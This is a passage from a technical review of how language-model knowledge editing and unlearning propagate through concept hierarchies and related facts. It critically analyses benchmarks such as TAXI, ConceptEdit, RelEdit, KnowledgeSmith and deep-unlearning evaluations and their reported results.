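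The tests contain little about categories. When Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of Wikidata to find real changes, most of the differences were in how the database classified things. For example, the *Encyclopédie* had changed from an instance of "encyclopedia" to one of "written work". They set these aside and chose six relations more likely to reflect changes in the world, such as head of government. RippleEdits includes chains of locations, in which a place inside a city is also inside the city's country, but these hold without exception and concern parts of places rather than kinds of things. TAXI and the concept edits by Wang and colleagues test categories directly.

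None of the three tests deliberately includes a default with an exception. Some of their rules have exceptions, but the tests treat them as strict. Under one RippleEdits rule, siblings have the same mother, which is false for many half-siblings. Applied to the edit about Prince, the rule would give him Carminowe's mother, but in the paper's own example of relation specificity, his mother should stay the same. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues write that spouses "typically" share citizenship, but under their rule, a model that correctly left a husband's nationality unchanged when his wife changed hers would get the question wrong.

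A test of individual facts could include exceptions without using categories. Suppose a club's footballers normally live in the country where it plays, but one player commutes from abroad. If an edit moves the club to another country, the other players' country of residence should change and the commuter's should not. The test should also include a question about which league the commuter now plays in. If that answer doesn't change either, the edit has probably failed to reach the commuter, so the correct answer about residence isn't evidence that the model accounted for the exception.

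## Do edits to a category reach its members?

Researchers have tested two kinds of edit to concept hierarchies. One moves a concept to a new category and should give it that category's properties. The other redefines a category, which may change what belongs to it. The edit "birds do not fly" is somewhat different from both, because it changes one property of a category and should pass down to most of its members.

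### Moving a concept to a new category

Powell and colleagues built TAXI to test the first kind. It contains 976 edits to 164 subjects, such as cobras and Labradors, in 41 categories. The categories fall into six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments), and every subject moves to each of the other categories in its group, so a cobra can become a dog or a bee. Each edit states only the new category, so the model has to infer from "a cobra is a kind of dog" that cobras bark, have four legs and have puppies.

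Powell and colleagues wrote two to ten properties for each category and turned them into multiple-choice questions. If an edit changes a Siamese cat into a dog, the choices for the question about its sound are "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". They scored the properties of the old category (P) and those of the new one (P*) separately.

- Consistency is the share of right answers about P* \ P, the properties that the new category has and the old one lacks. These answers should change.
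- Invariance is the share of right answers about P* ∩ P, the properties that both categories have. These answers should stay the same.

For the Siamese, Powell and colleagues list ten properties of dogs. Cats share six of them: they are born in a litter, have fur, have four legs, walk, are domesticated and live as pets. The other four are barking, liking to fetch, having puppies and being a mammal. Suppose the edited model gets barking and being a mammal right, misses the other two, and gets five of the six shared properties right. Its consistency is 2/4 = 0.50 and its invariance is 5/6 = 0.83. The consistency score is too high, because the printed list for cats omits that they are mammals, so the model gets credit for a change it didn't have to make. For the cobra, only consistency applies, because snakes and dogs share none of the listed properties.

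The table gives the results for Llama-2 with seven billion weights.

| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context editing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The unedited model scored below chance (about 0.25) on consistency because it had learned the old answer and gave it. Fine-tuning made the model name the new category almost every time, but its answers about the properties that should have changed were no better than chance.

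ROME's consistency of 0.43 includes the 22% of edits that failed outright. If the model scored 0.14 on those, as it did before editing, the edits that worked averaged about (0.43 − 0.22 × 0.14) / 0.78 = 0.51. ROME's successful edits may therefore have spread as well as in-context edits did, although ROME was far behind on RippleEdits. Powell and colleagues suspect that having the answer in the prompt helped in-context editing on RippleEdits. This is probably also why it got a perfect score on reversed questions, such as "One type of cow is a…". Having the answer there helps less with consistency, since the prompt never mentions barking.

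The human scores come from 19 people who answered 100 questions each. Powell and colleagues conclude that people are nearly twice as consistent as the best editing method. But the people had clearer instructions than the models. Their instructions told them to imagine that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, and gave the example that a parrot reclassified as a fish would have scales. The models got at most one sentence beginning "Imagine that", so part of the gap may come from the instructions.

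Those instructions also determine how far the edit should reach. Ordinarily, an animal moved to a new category keeps the traits that people have observed directly, such as the dissected squid's lack of a shell. People have often observed that cobras hiss and have no legs, so if zoologists reclassified cobras as dogs, the sensible conclusion would be that some dogs hiss. TAXI's answers are right only if the edit describes an imaginary world in which a cobra has all the usual properties of a dog. Fine-tuning and ROME don't indicate to the model that this is the intended meaning, so some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable.

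Powell and colleagues call half of the subjects in TAXI "atypical", and these followed the edits slightly better than the typical ones (0.45 against 0.40 with ROME). In the experiments with made-up properties, by contrast, models extended a property more readily to members that resembled the rest of their category. The two results don't conflict, because "atypical" in TAXI means rarely written about. A Pekingese counts as an atypical dog because people write about it less than about a Labrador. In a large collection of text, the typical names appear about ten times as often as the atypical ones. Subjects that appear less often in a model's training data may be easier to reclassify, but TAXI doesn't show what happens to members that are unlike the rest of their category.

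### Giving a category a new definition

In ConceptEdit, Wang and colleagues edit the category itself. The test has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from DBpedia, and each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For example, "military person" gets the definition of "jockey", someone who rides horses in races. Both concepts belong to the same broad class, or superclass. In a second version of the test, the new definition comes from a different superclass, so "military person" is redefined as a place where people live.

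To find out whether an edit affects a concept's instances, Wang and colleagues ask the model before and after editing whether an instance belongs to the concept. With I = 1 for "yes" and I = 0 for "no", the score is

Instance Change = I(before) − I(after)

An edit scores 1 if the answer changes from "yes" to "no", 0 if it stays the same, and −1 if it changes from "no" to "yes". The table shows the average scores for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when both definitions come from the same superclass.

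| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% |
| In-context editing | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% |

With ROME, about a third of the instances (32.7%) lost their membership. The share was similar when the new definition came from a different superclass (34.5%), but lower on the other models: 23% on GPT-2 XL, 14% on GPT-J and 11% on Mistral. All of these figures are whole multiples of 1/452 (32.7% is 148 out of 452), which suggests that Wang and colleagues checked one instance per concept instead of all 8,767 instances.

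Reliability is the share of word pieces in the new definition that the model predicts correctly. A model can get some of those right by accident, so a reliability of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the edits worked. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a ROME edit that should have redefined "cyclist" as a set of television episodes. The edited model still wrote that a cyclist is a person who rides a bicycle, yet its reliability score was 37.5%.

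Wang and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 compare the edited models' definitions with the old and new ones. After fine-tuning, 366 of the 452 were closer to the new definition and 71 to the old one. The fine-tuned model could usually write the new definition, but it changed its answer about membership in only three cases. Results differed little between concepts in the middle of the hierarchy and those at the bottom, although Luo and colleagues found the lowest level the easiest to edit.

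A possible explanation is that the model stores a definition in one place and links instances to it in another. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Meng and colleagues added noise to a prompt and then restored single internal states. For questions that named both an instance and a concept such as "publisher", attention in roughly the first ten layers mattered more than it had for the definition alone. ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward parts, so they may alter the definition without altering that link.

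### Should a new definition expel the old members?

Whether a high Instance Change is good depends on what the edit means. Earle Wheeler, an American general, is one of ConceptEdit's instances of "military person". If the edit changes the meaning of the phrase, Wheeler is no longer a military person unless he also raced horses, and the model should answer "no" when asked whether he is one. But if the edit states something new about military people, Wheeler is still one of them, and the model should infer that he rides in races. A model that made this second inference, called inheritance, for every member would score zero on Instance Change.

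Brachman's distinction between definitions and typical properties favours the first interpretation, because a definition determines what falls under a concept. Wang and colleagues' paper has elements of both interpretations, since it treats a higher Instance Change as better but warns in its abstract that editing can "distort" a model's knowledge of instances.

Even when a category's definition really changes, some or all of its members may still belong to it. Niu and colleagues' opening example is "gender", whose definition changes from a binary classification based on biological sex to an identity that also has a psychological side. In their diagram, male and female are still genders after the change, and non-binary is added. Yet under their version of Instance Change, it would count as a failure if the model still said that male was a gender.

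Instance Change measures how often an edit cuts the link between a concept and a known member, whether the model's new "no" is correct or a result of damage. If an edit broke a model so badly that it answered "no" to every question about membership, its Instance Change would be 100%.

### Old members, new members and the classes above

RelEdit uses the same 452 concepts and tests each edit with more questions. In one example, it changes the definition of "island" to "athlete who plays American football".

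| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instance Change | Is Saba Island an island? | No |
| Portability | Is the football player Adam Bisnowaty an island? | Yes |
| Instance Locality | Is Salyut 6 a space station? | Same as before |
| Alignment Belong | Does "island" belong to the superclass "species"? | Yes |
| Alignment Compare | Do "island" and "American football player" have the same superclass? | Yes |

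"Species" is the class at the top of DBpedia's branch for people. The first three criteria concern instances, and the last two concern concepts.

Niu and colleagues tested five existing methods and one of their own, MICE. Like MeLLo, MICE keeps the edits in a separate list and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The next table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B when the new definition comes from a different superclass. The first column is 100% minus Instance Change, so it can be compared with the second.

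| Method | Old members accepted (should be 0%) | New members accepted (should be 100%) | Unrelated memberships kept | New superclass accepted | Shared superclass accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 4% | 88% | 31% | 9% |
| MEND | 86% | 4% | 87% | 32% | 10% |
| ROME | 56% | 12% | 88% | 49% | 32% |
| MEMIT | 60% | 20% | 89% | 52% | 30% |
| In-context editing | 94% | 30% | 86% | 79% | 93% |
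| MICE | 87% | 36% | 87% | 75% | 94% |

After every kind of edit, the model accepted old members more often than new ones. ROME had the highest Instance Change, at 44%, but the edited model accepted few of the members that fit the new definition. The new definition excludes Saba Island and includes Bisnowaty, yet the edited model was still much more likely to call Saba Island an island than Bisnowaty.

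Results on the other three models in the main comparison were not much better. None of the five existing methods made any model accept new members more often than old ones by more than 2.5 percentage points. With MICE, the difference reached 15 points on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but was close to zero on Mistral.

Niu and colleagues rate in-context editing highly for its scores on Portability and the superclass questions. But the expected answer to all of those questions is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would get full marks on them and zero on Instance Change. In-context editing on Mistral came close to this, accepting 92% of new members but also 99.8% of old ones. The test has no question about whether "island" still belongs to its old superclass, "place", so it can't detect a model that accepts every superclass it is offered.

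The scores are higher when both definitions come from the same superclass. On Mistral, the average score for accepting the new superclass was 91%, compared with 78% when the definitions came from different superclasses. Niu and colleagues suggest that a change spreads more easily between related concepts. A simpler explanation is that these edits leave the superclass unchanged. If "military person" gets the definition of "jockey", for example, the model can answer correctly without having learned anything from the edit.

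Larger models did not solve the problem. Niu and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. After ROME edits that changed the superclass, the largest accepted 77% of old members and 46% of new ones. Niu and colleagues also used a language model to generate extra edits that state the membership of particular instances. Adding these improved MEMIT's scores on old and new members but slightly lowered its score for recognising a shared superclass. The extra edits directly state some of the consequences that the edited model should have inferred.

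### Repeated edits and newer models

In the experiments so far, the researchers restored the original model after each edit, but developers who maintain a model would make many edits in a row. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, using the edits from ConceptEdit on LLaMA-2 7B. They used ROME on its own and with a restraint called PRUNE, which shrinks the largest components of the accumulated weight change. Efficacy in the table measures how well the model still recalls all the new definitions after the last edit.

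| Edits made | ROME: efficacy | ROME: Instance Change | With PRUNE: efficacy | With PRUNE: Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 25% | 76% | 25% |
| 50 | 55% | 12% | 57% | 8% |
| 100 | 28% | 10% | 46% | 20% |
| 200 | 10% | −9% | 36% | 32% |

The negative score means that more instances gained membership than lost it. Ma and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence that ROME changes a definition without changing how the concept relates to its instances. That may explain the results after the first few dozen edits. After 200 edits, however, the model reproduced so little of the new definitions that there was hardly any change to propagate, and its score on mathematical word problems had fallen to zero. With PRUNE, Instance Change rose from 8% to 32% while efficacy fell from 57% to 36%. Some of that rise was probably due to damage to the model, since it excluded more instances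 while reproducing less of the new definitions.

There appear to be no published results on whether category edits reach members in models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models with such scores are the Qwen2 models from 2024. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ConceptEdit on Llama 3 8B and on Qwen2.5-7B, which is slightly newer than Qwen2. After 4,000 sequential edits using definitions from other superclasses, their method reached 79% reliability on Llama 3, compared with 70% for AlphaEdit and zero for ROME and MEMIT. But they reported only reliability, generalisation and locality, so the better methods may have preserved the wording of the definitions without affecting instances.

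*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends concept edits to models that also process images. It tests whether an edit made with one picture of a concept carries over to other pictures of the same concept, and whether the model can then recall facts about it. This measures recognition, not whether a change to a general concept reaches the narrower ones below it.

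The lack of newer results matters most for in-context editing. The strongest recent models apply rules in the prompt reliably, so they would probably do much better on TAXI than Llama-2 did. AlphaEdit's low scores on dependent facts give less reason to expect a similar improvement from weight edits.

### Exceptions in the tests

None of these tests checks whether an edit leaves exceptions unchanged. TAXI's birds are sparrows, canaries, woodpeckers and partridges, all of which fly. A few of its other animals are real exceptions, but the expected answers don't account for them. TAXI lists "hatched from an egg" as a property of all its snakes, including copperheads, which give birth to live young. It also lists "makes honey" for *Megachile*, a genus of solitary bees that make none.

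This can make a correct answer count as an error. Suppose an edit turns copperheads into birds. Snakes and birds both have "hatched from an egg" on their lists, so the expected answer is that copperheads still hatch from eggs. But copperheads in particular give birth to live young, and this more specific fact should override what is normal for birds, just as the nautilus keeps its shell when the default for molluscs changes. A model that kept this exception would lose a point for invariance.

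Adding exceptions such as penguins and ostriches to the tests would be informative only for a method that also changes most ordinary members. A method that changes nothing below the edited concept, like fine-tuning on Mistral, would get a perfect score for sparing exceptions. No method tested on TAXI got even half of the changed properties right.

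## Does it matter how high in the hierarchy the change is made?

A change to "animal" has more concepts below it than a change to "sparrow", so it might be harder to make or leave more errors behind. Luo and colleagues looked for such differences with KnowledgeSmith, which applies editing and unlearning at three levels. They concluded that editing tends to spread too far, unlearning tends not to spread far enough, and changes at the top level reach a lower maximum accuracy than changes at the bottom. The detailed results in their appendices only partly support these conclusions.

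### How KnowledgeSmith works

Luo and colleagues express their single optimisation problem for editing and unlearning as a formula. Let θ be a model's original weights, θ′ its new weights, Q⁺ the questions whose answers should change and Q⁻ the questions whose answers should not. The aim is to find the θ′ that minimises

L_task(θ′; Q⁺) + λ_pres · L_pres(θ′; Q⁻) + λ_reg · R(θ′, θ)

L_task measures how far the answers to Q⁺ are from their target, L_pres measures how far the answers to Q⁻ have moved, and R measures how much the weights have changed. The two λs set how much L_pres and R count. In theory, editing and unlearning differ only in the target, which is a new answer for an edit and a neutral one for unlearning.

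The main experiments used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn, which trains a model on replacement text, for unlearning. They covered 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, and between 1 and 10,000 training examples. GPT-4o organised knowledge in biology, economics, history and physics into root, intermediate and leaf levels. A GPT model then wrote multiple-choice questions with four options for each level, and the researchers spot-checked the results. In biology, for example, the questions concerned the DNA double helix:

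| Level | What an example question asks |
|---|---|
| Root | What the double helix is |
| Intermediate | How its discovery changed molecular biology |
| Leaf | How it affected medicine |

KnowledgeSmith's levels are broader and narrower questions about one topic, not kinds and subkinds. The double helix's impact on medicine, for example, is not a kind of double helix and inherits nothing from it. The paper also applies the levels inconsistently. "When was the DNA double helix discovered?" is a leaf question in its main diagram but a root question in its list of templates. KnowledgeSmith therefore can't show whether a change to "bird" reaches sparrows, although it could still show whether broad questions are harder to change than narrow ones.

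### Does editing over-spread and unlearning under-spread?

Luo and colleagues define over-spreading as the average change in a model's answers to related questions, and under-spreading as the share of those answers that stay the same. In practice, they estimated both from accuracy on chained questions, which require the model to combine several facts. If A is that accuracy, then

over-spreading after an edit = 1 − A

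under-spreading after unlearning = A

If an edit and unlearning both leave a model with 75% accuracy, the edit scores 25% for over-spreading and unlearning scores 75% for under-spreading. The published results look similar, with over-spreading plotted on a scale from 18% to 28% and under-spreading on one from 72% to 82%. If the plots follow the formulas, accuracy was in the same range for both methods, and the apparent contrast comes from the scoring.

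The formula for edits also can't separate under-propagation from damage, because it averages over two types of chained question. Luo and colleagues list chained questions among those whose answers should change, so low accuracy after an edit could mean that the edit failed to reach them, which is under-propagation. But some of their chained questions should keep the same answers. For example, one asks which scientists' discovery of the structure of DNA influenced modern genetics, and an edit to the date of the discovery shouldn't affect the answer. Low accuracy on questions of this type indicates damage.

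In the unlearning experiments, Luo and colleagues also put the replacement fact in the retain set, so that the model would learn it instead of returning to the old fact or giving a neutral answer. High accuracy on chained questions could then mean that the replacement had spread correctly. In effect, they compared two ways of teaching a model a new fact.

Their open-ended questions give better evidence of a difference between editing and unlearning. GPT-4o judged the answers and found over-spreading in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning (for example, a change to DNA's discovery date also changes RNA's). It found contradictions in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after unlearning. "Under-forgetting" was more common after unlearning (35%, against 20% after editing), but the example given, a model that still dates the discovery of the double helix to 1953, shows a failure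 to change the fact itself rather than a failure to reach related facts.

Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also suggest that AlphaEdit did more damage than ReLearn. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 59% to about 25%, the level of guessing, after AlphaEdit used 1,000 examples. After ReLearn it still scored 59%, but its accuracy on the changed facts had barely moved. For QwQ-32B, accuracy on those facts was identical at every level and with every number of examples. ReLearn's changes may have spread too little because it changed so little to begin with.

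The comparison covers 13 models, but probably only nine have separate results for editing and unlearning. For the other four, two Mistral and two Gemma models, the editing and unlearning tables are almost identical to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

It is also unclear where in the hierarchy over-spreading occurs. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that editing over-spreads "especially at higher nodes", but in their results that it does so especially at lower levels. In an appendix on changing five facts in a row, they describe edits as "robust and localized" and unlearning as "inherently more disruptive", which conflicts with the main text. In the appendix, accuracy on the first fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% over five edits, and from 54.2% to 27.2% over five rounds of unlearning. The larger drop would indicate damage if the score counts the replacement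 answer as correct, but successful unlearning if it counts the original answer as correct.

### Do changes at the top have a lower ceiling?

Luo and colleagues report that leaf changes can reach "near-perfect" accuracy and that root changes have a lower maximum. But the accuracy scale in the plot they cite stops at 23.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores can fall below 25% because a model that knows the old answer tends to choose it over the new one. A rise to 25% may therefore mean only that the model has lost the old answer, without learning the new one.

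The appendix gives accuracy for every model, subject and level. Almost all scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each subject had 24 questions, so one answer changes a score by about four percentage points. After unlearning with one example, a model's scores were nearly always the same at all three levels. The researchers therefore probably trained on material from different levels but tested on the same questions each time.

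The table below averages the scores over all four subjects and over training with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. For AlphaEdit, the scores for 10,000 examples are identical to those for 1,000. The second row includes only the seven models that mostly kept their general knowledge: two Llama models, three Qwen3 models, QwQ and DeepSeek. The last row comes from a separate experiment with MEND.

| Method | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
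|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, all 13 models | 26.5% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| AlphaEdit, seven models | 22.7% | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| MEND | 30.1% | 28.2% | 35.0% |

With AlphaEdit, root edits did no worse than edits at other levels. The highest single scores follow the claimed order (83% for a leaf edit, 71% for an intermediate edit and 63% for a root edit), but each comes from one model on one subject after a single training example. All three scores fell when the training set grew to ten examples.

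Some of the other high scores probably come from broken models. After 1,000 examples, Gemma 2B had the same scores for root and leaf edits: 45.8% in biology and history, 54.2% in economics and 58.3% in physics. Its general knowledge score was then about 23%, which is worse than guessing. The same scores recur in other models whose general knowledge had collapsed. Most likely, these models chose the same letter for every question and that letter was correct about half the time. The correct answer is A in all four sample questions in the paper.

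The MEND results partly support the claim. Leaf edits had the highest accuracy in 19 of 20 comparisons, but intermediate edits had the lowest in 17, so difficulty did not rise steadily towards the root. In a further experiment with gradient ascent, many scores were at or below chance. After 10,000 examples, the root had the lowest or tied-lowest score in three subjects and the highest in economics.

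Luo and colleagues also conclude that historical knowledge is harder to change than knowledge of other subjects. But all the history questions they print are about the American Declaration of Independence, so the low scores may reflect that topic more than history in general.

### Changes in the weights

Luo and colleagues looked for an explanation of the spreading in the weights. Any weight matrix W factors into

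W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are the matching directions in its output. The singular values in Σ set how strongly the layer maps each input direction to its matching output direction. A change to W can therefore rescale directions by altering Σ or rotate them by altering U and V.

Editing changed the singular values moderately and left the directions mostly aligned with the old ones, while unlearning sharply shrank some singular values. Luo and colleagues infer that an edit redirects knowledge through a small rotation that disturbs related facts, and that unlearning weakens a few directions and doesn't affect related facts.

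The inference is weak because many facts can share a direction, so shrinking it could affect more knowledge than rotating it slightly would. U and V were also less stable after unlearning, which suggests that unlearning rotated directions more than editing did. The models' internal states also changed more after unlearning. After 100 examples, their similarity to the original model's states was 0.80 for editing and 0.57 for unlearning, where 1 means no change. To test the explanation, researchers could undo only the rotation or only the rescaling and see whether the related answers recover.

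They also found that leaf changes were concentrated in later layers and root changes were spread across the network. This result is hard to interpret for AlphaEdit, which normally changes only a few layers that the developer chooses in advance.

### Broader and narrower terms

In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) used real kinds and subkinds as the levels. Their test, HierarchyData, contains 99 chains, such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain supplies one specific edit ("A British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and one abstract edit ("A cat is a kind of plant"). They applied fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and LoRA (which trains a small add-on to the weights) to GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

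They measured how "perplexing" a new fact is by how improbable the model finds it before the edit:

perplexingness = −log P_before(new object | subject, relation)

Applying the same formula to the probability after the edit measures how ineffective the edit was. The abstract facts were significantly more perplexing than the specific ones for all three models. The next table gives the p-values from tests of whether the abstract facts were also harder to edit, with values below 0.05 counted as significant.

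| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ROME | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| MEMIT | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |

Abstract facts were significantly harder to edit in only three of the twelve combinations. Ge and colleagues describe a test that looks for a difference in only one direction. If that is the test they used, abstract facts may even have been easier to edit in the combinations with p-values close to 1.

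Perplexingness predicted failure more consistently than level did. On HierarchyData, it correlated significantly with ineffectiveness in ten of the twelve combinations, all except ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J. The coefficients were 0.86 to 0.89 for fine-tuning and LoRA on the two GPT-2 models. On 2,000 facts from CounterFact, which has no levels, the correlation was significant in all twelve combinations, though the coefficients ranged from 0.06 to 0.64.

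### Is it height or implausibility?

HierarchyData's abstract edits are higher in the hierarchy, but they are also more radical. Turning a cat into a plant is a bigger change than turning a British Shorthair into a dog. Ge and colleagues suggest that abstract edits are harder because they imply changes further down, since British Shorthairs would become plants too. But they add that popular methods usually leave such dependent facts unchanged, and they test only the edited sentence. The simpler explanation is that abstract edits are harder because they are less plausible.

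The plausibility of the edits could also explain why ConceptEdit, the test by Wang and colleagues, found little difference between concepts in the middle of the hierarchy and those at the bottom. Its edits replace one concept's definition with another's, so they don't necessarily become less plausible higher up, as the edits in HierarchyData do.

Differences in scoring may also matter. HierarchyData measures the probability of a new category, ConceptEdit measures the share of a definition's word pieces that the model predicts correctly, and KnowledgeSmith measures which of four options the model chooses. The length of the new text could also affect how hard an edit is. Ma and colleagues found that repeated ROME edits worked less well on concepts than on ordinary facts and damaged general abilities sooner. They attribute this to the abstractness of concepts, but a definition is also longer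 than the name of a city or a sport.

A fairer test would vary height and implausibility separately. For example, "A British Shorthair is a kind of plant" and "A cat is a kind of plant" both move an animal into the plant category, but at different heights in the hierarchy. Researchers could also choose pairs of edits to which the model assigns equally low probability before editing. If the higher edit were still harder, height would be a likely cause.

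An edit higher in the hierarchy can leave more errors than a lower one, even if the model accepts both equally well, because more answers depend on it. If each edit fails to reach one in three of the subconcepts it should change, an edit that should change 30 leaves 10 wrong answers, and one that should change 300 leaves 100. HierarchyData doesn't test subconcepts after an edit, and KnowledgeSmith's levels don't contain any.

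### Using editing methods to unlearn

KnowledgeSmith uses its unlearning method to teach a model a new fact. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses editing methods to make a model forget, treating unlearning as an edit that changes the model's answer to a refusal, such as "I don't know".

The paper compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods on general facts from the model's original training, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and on details of invented contracts taught to the model by fine-tuning. The table shows how much of the original answer Llama-2 7B still gave, from 0 to 1. A good method scores low on questions the model should forget and high on those it should retain. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the general facts and 1.0 on the contracts.

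| Method | General facts: forget | General facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| GRACE (editing) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent (unlearning) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

WISE and GRACE store edits separately from the model's main weights. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on a retain set to gradient ascent.

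The outcome depended on the particular method and on how the model had learned the facts. On general facts, AlphaEdit removed more of what it should have removed than gradient difference did and also preserved more of the rest, while gradient ascent destroyed the answers that should have been kept. On the contracts, AlphaEdit lost most of what it should have kept, while GRACE removed nothing. These results don't fit a general rule that editing spreads changes too far and unlearning doesn't spread them far enough.

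Li and colleagues suggest that models store knowledge from pretraining differently than knowledge from fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that AlphaEdit protects a sample of facts from Wikipedia, which wouldn't include invented contracts.

ROME and MEMIT broke the model when they were used to make it forget many questions one by one. Because every question can have the same refusal as its new answer, Li and colleagues tried joining several questions into one edit. They scored the results by adding the retain score to 1 minus the forget score. A perfect result is 2, and a model that has lost everything gets 1. With 80 questions joined in groups of five, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit (1.64) and slightly above gradient difference (1.60).

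Forgetting was less complete when the researchers reworded the questions. For the general facts, AlphaEdit's forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46. A low score also doesn't guarantee a sensible refusal. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago". Twenty human raters found AlphaEdit's answers more relevant and more trustworthy when the model had written a refusal suited to each question before the edit.

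If a developer deletes the fact that penguins can't fly, the model needs a defeater to stop it from concluding that they can because they are birds. A refusal could serve this purpose, with the model edited to answer "I don't know" to "Do penguins fly?" But Li and colleagues tested separate questions rather than levels of a hierarchy, so their results don't show whether a refusal about penguins would also cover emperor penguins, or whether the model would still name penguins when asked which birds can't fly.

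## Does unlearning reach subconcepts and the facts that imply the target?

A model that answers "I don't know" may still know enough to work out the answer. Suppose it has learned three facts about an invented family:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

If a developer makes a model forget one fact but not two others that together imply it, anyone who gets those two out of the model can deduce the forgotten one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this to define a stricter standard, under which a fact is gone only if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows.

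### When is a fact really gone?

Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts it has lost, and R the rules that connect facts. Ω(K \ U, R) is everything that follows from the remaining facts. For a target fact k, unlearning is

- superficial if the model has lost k, but k is still in Ω(K \ U, R);
- deep if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R);
- minimal if it is deep and losing only some of the facts in U would not have been enough.

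The rule that matters in the family example is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

which means that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. Losing only the target is superficial. Losing the target and the fact about Wyatt's father is deep and minimal, and so is losing the target and the fact about Camila's husband. Losing all three is deep but not minimal. As with contraction in AGM, logic alone doesn't determine which minimal set to choose.

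This standard is stricter than the usual aim of making a model behave as if it had never learned the fact. A model that had never read that Wyatt is Camila's child, but had read the other two facts, could still deduce it.

Wu and colleagues measure reach by recall. If U* is the minimal set that the lost facts cover best, then

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

A second score, accuracy, is the share of facts outside U* that the model still knows. In the family example, a method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/2, because each minimal set contains two facts. Any recall below 1 leaves the target unprotected, because it still follows from the remaining facts.

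### How far do ordinary methods reach?

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught these facts to four language models by fine-tuning, then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Removing one fact deeply could require removing more than ten others.

The researchers tested gradient ascent and three other methods. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a version of gradient ascent that limits how far the model moves from its original predictions. The task vector method trains the model further on the target, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter adjusts the model's next-word probabilities. Each method has a setting for how strongly it unlearns, so they measured recall with accuracy held at 80% or more, and accuracy with recall held at 80%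 or more. The table shows the averages for the two larger models.

| Method | Recall, Llama 2 7B | Recall, Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 75% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 70% | 44% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 58% | 48% | 64% | 63% |

No method reached 80% on both scores. Who's Harry Potter did much worse than the others, with an accuracy of 7% on Llama 2 and 19% on Llama 3. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss, so the difficulty was in also removing the premises that imply it.

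The researchers gave each method the target fact but no information about what implied it, so the methods probably removed the premises only because stronger unlearning erased nearby facts in general. That would explain why accuracy fell so much as recall rose. Gradient ascent had lower accuracy on the two smaller models (62% and 66%). Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, which helps unlearning spread along them.

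Some of the premises that count towards recall would not reveal the target, because the rules treat what is usually true as always true. For example, Xavier's son could be from an earlier marriage, in which case Camila is not his mother. Another printed rule counts a daughter's husband as her parents' child. A model that kept such facts would lose recall even though they reveal little about the target.

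### Cutting the paths to a fact

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the premises before unlearning anything. Their method, DUMIC, has three stages:

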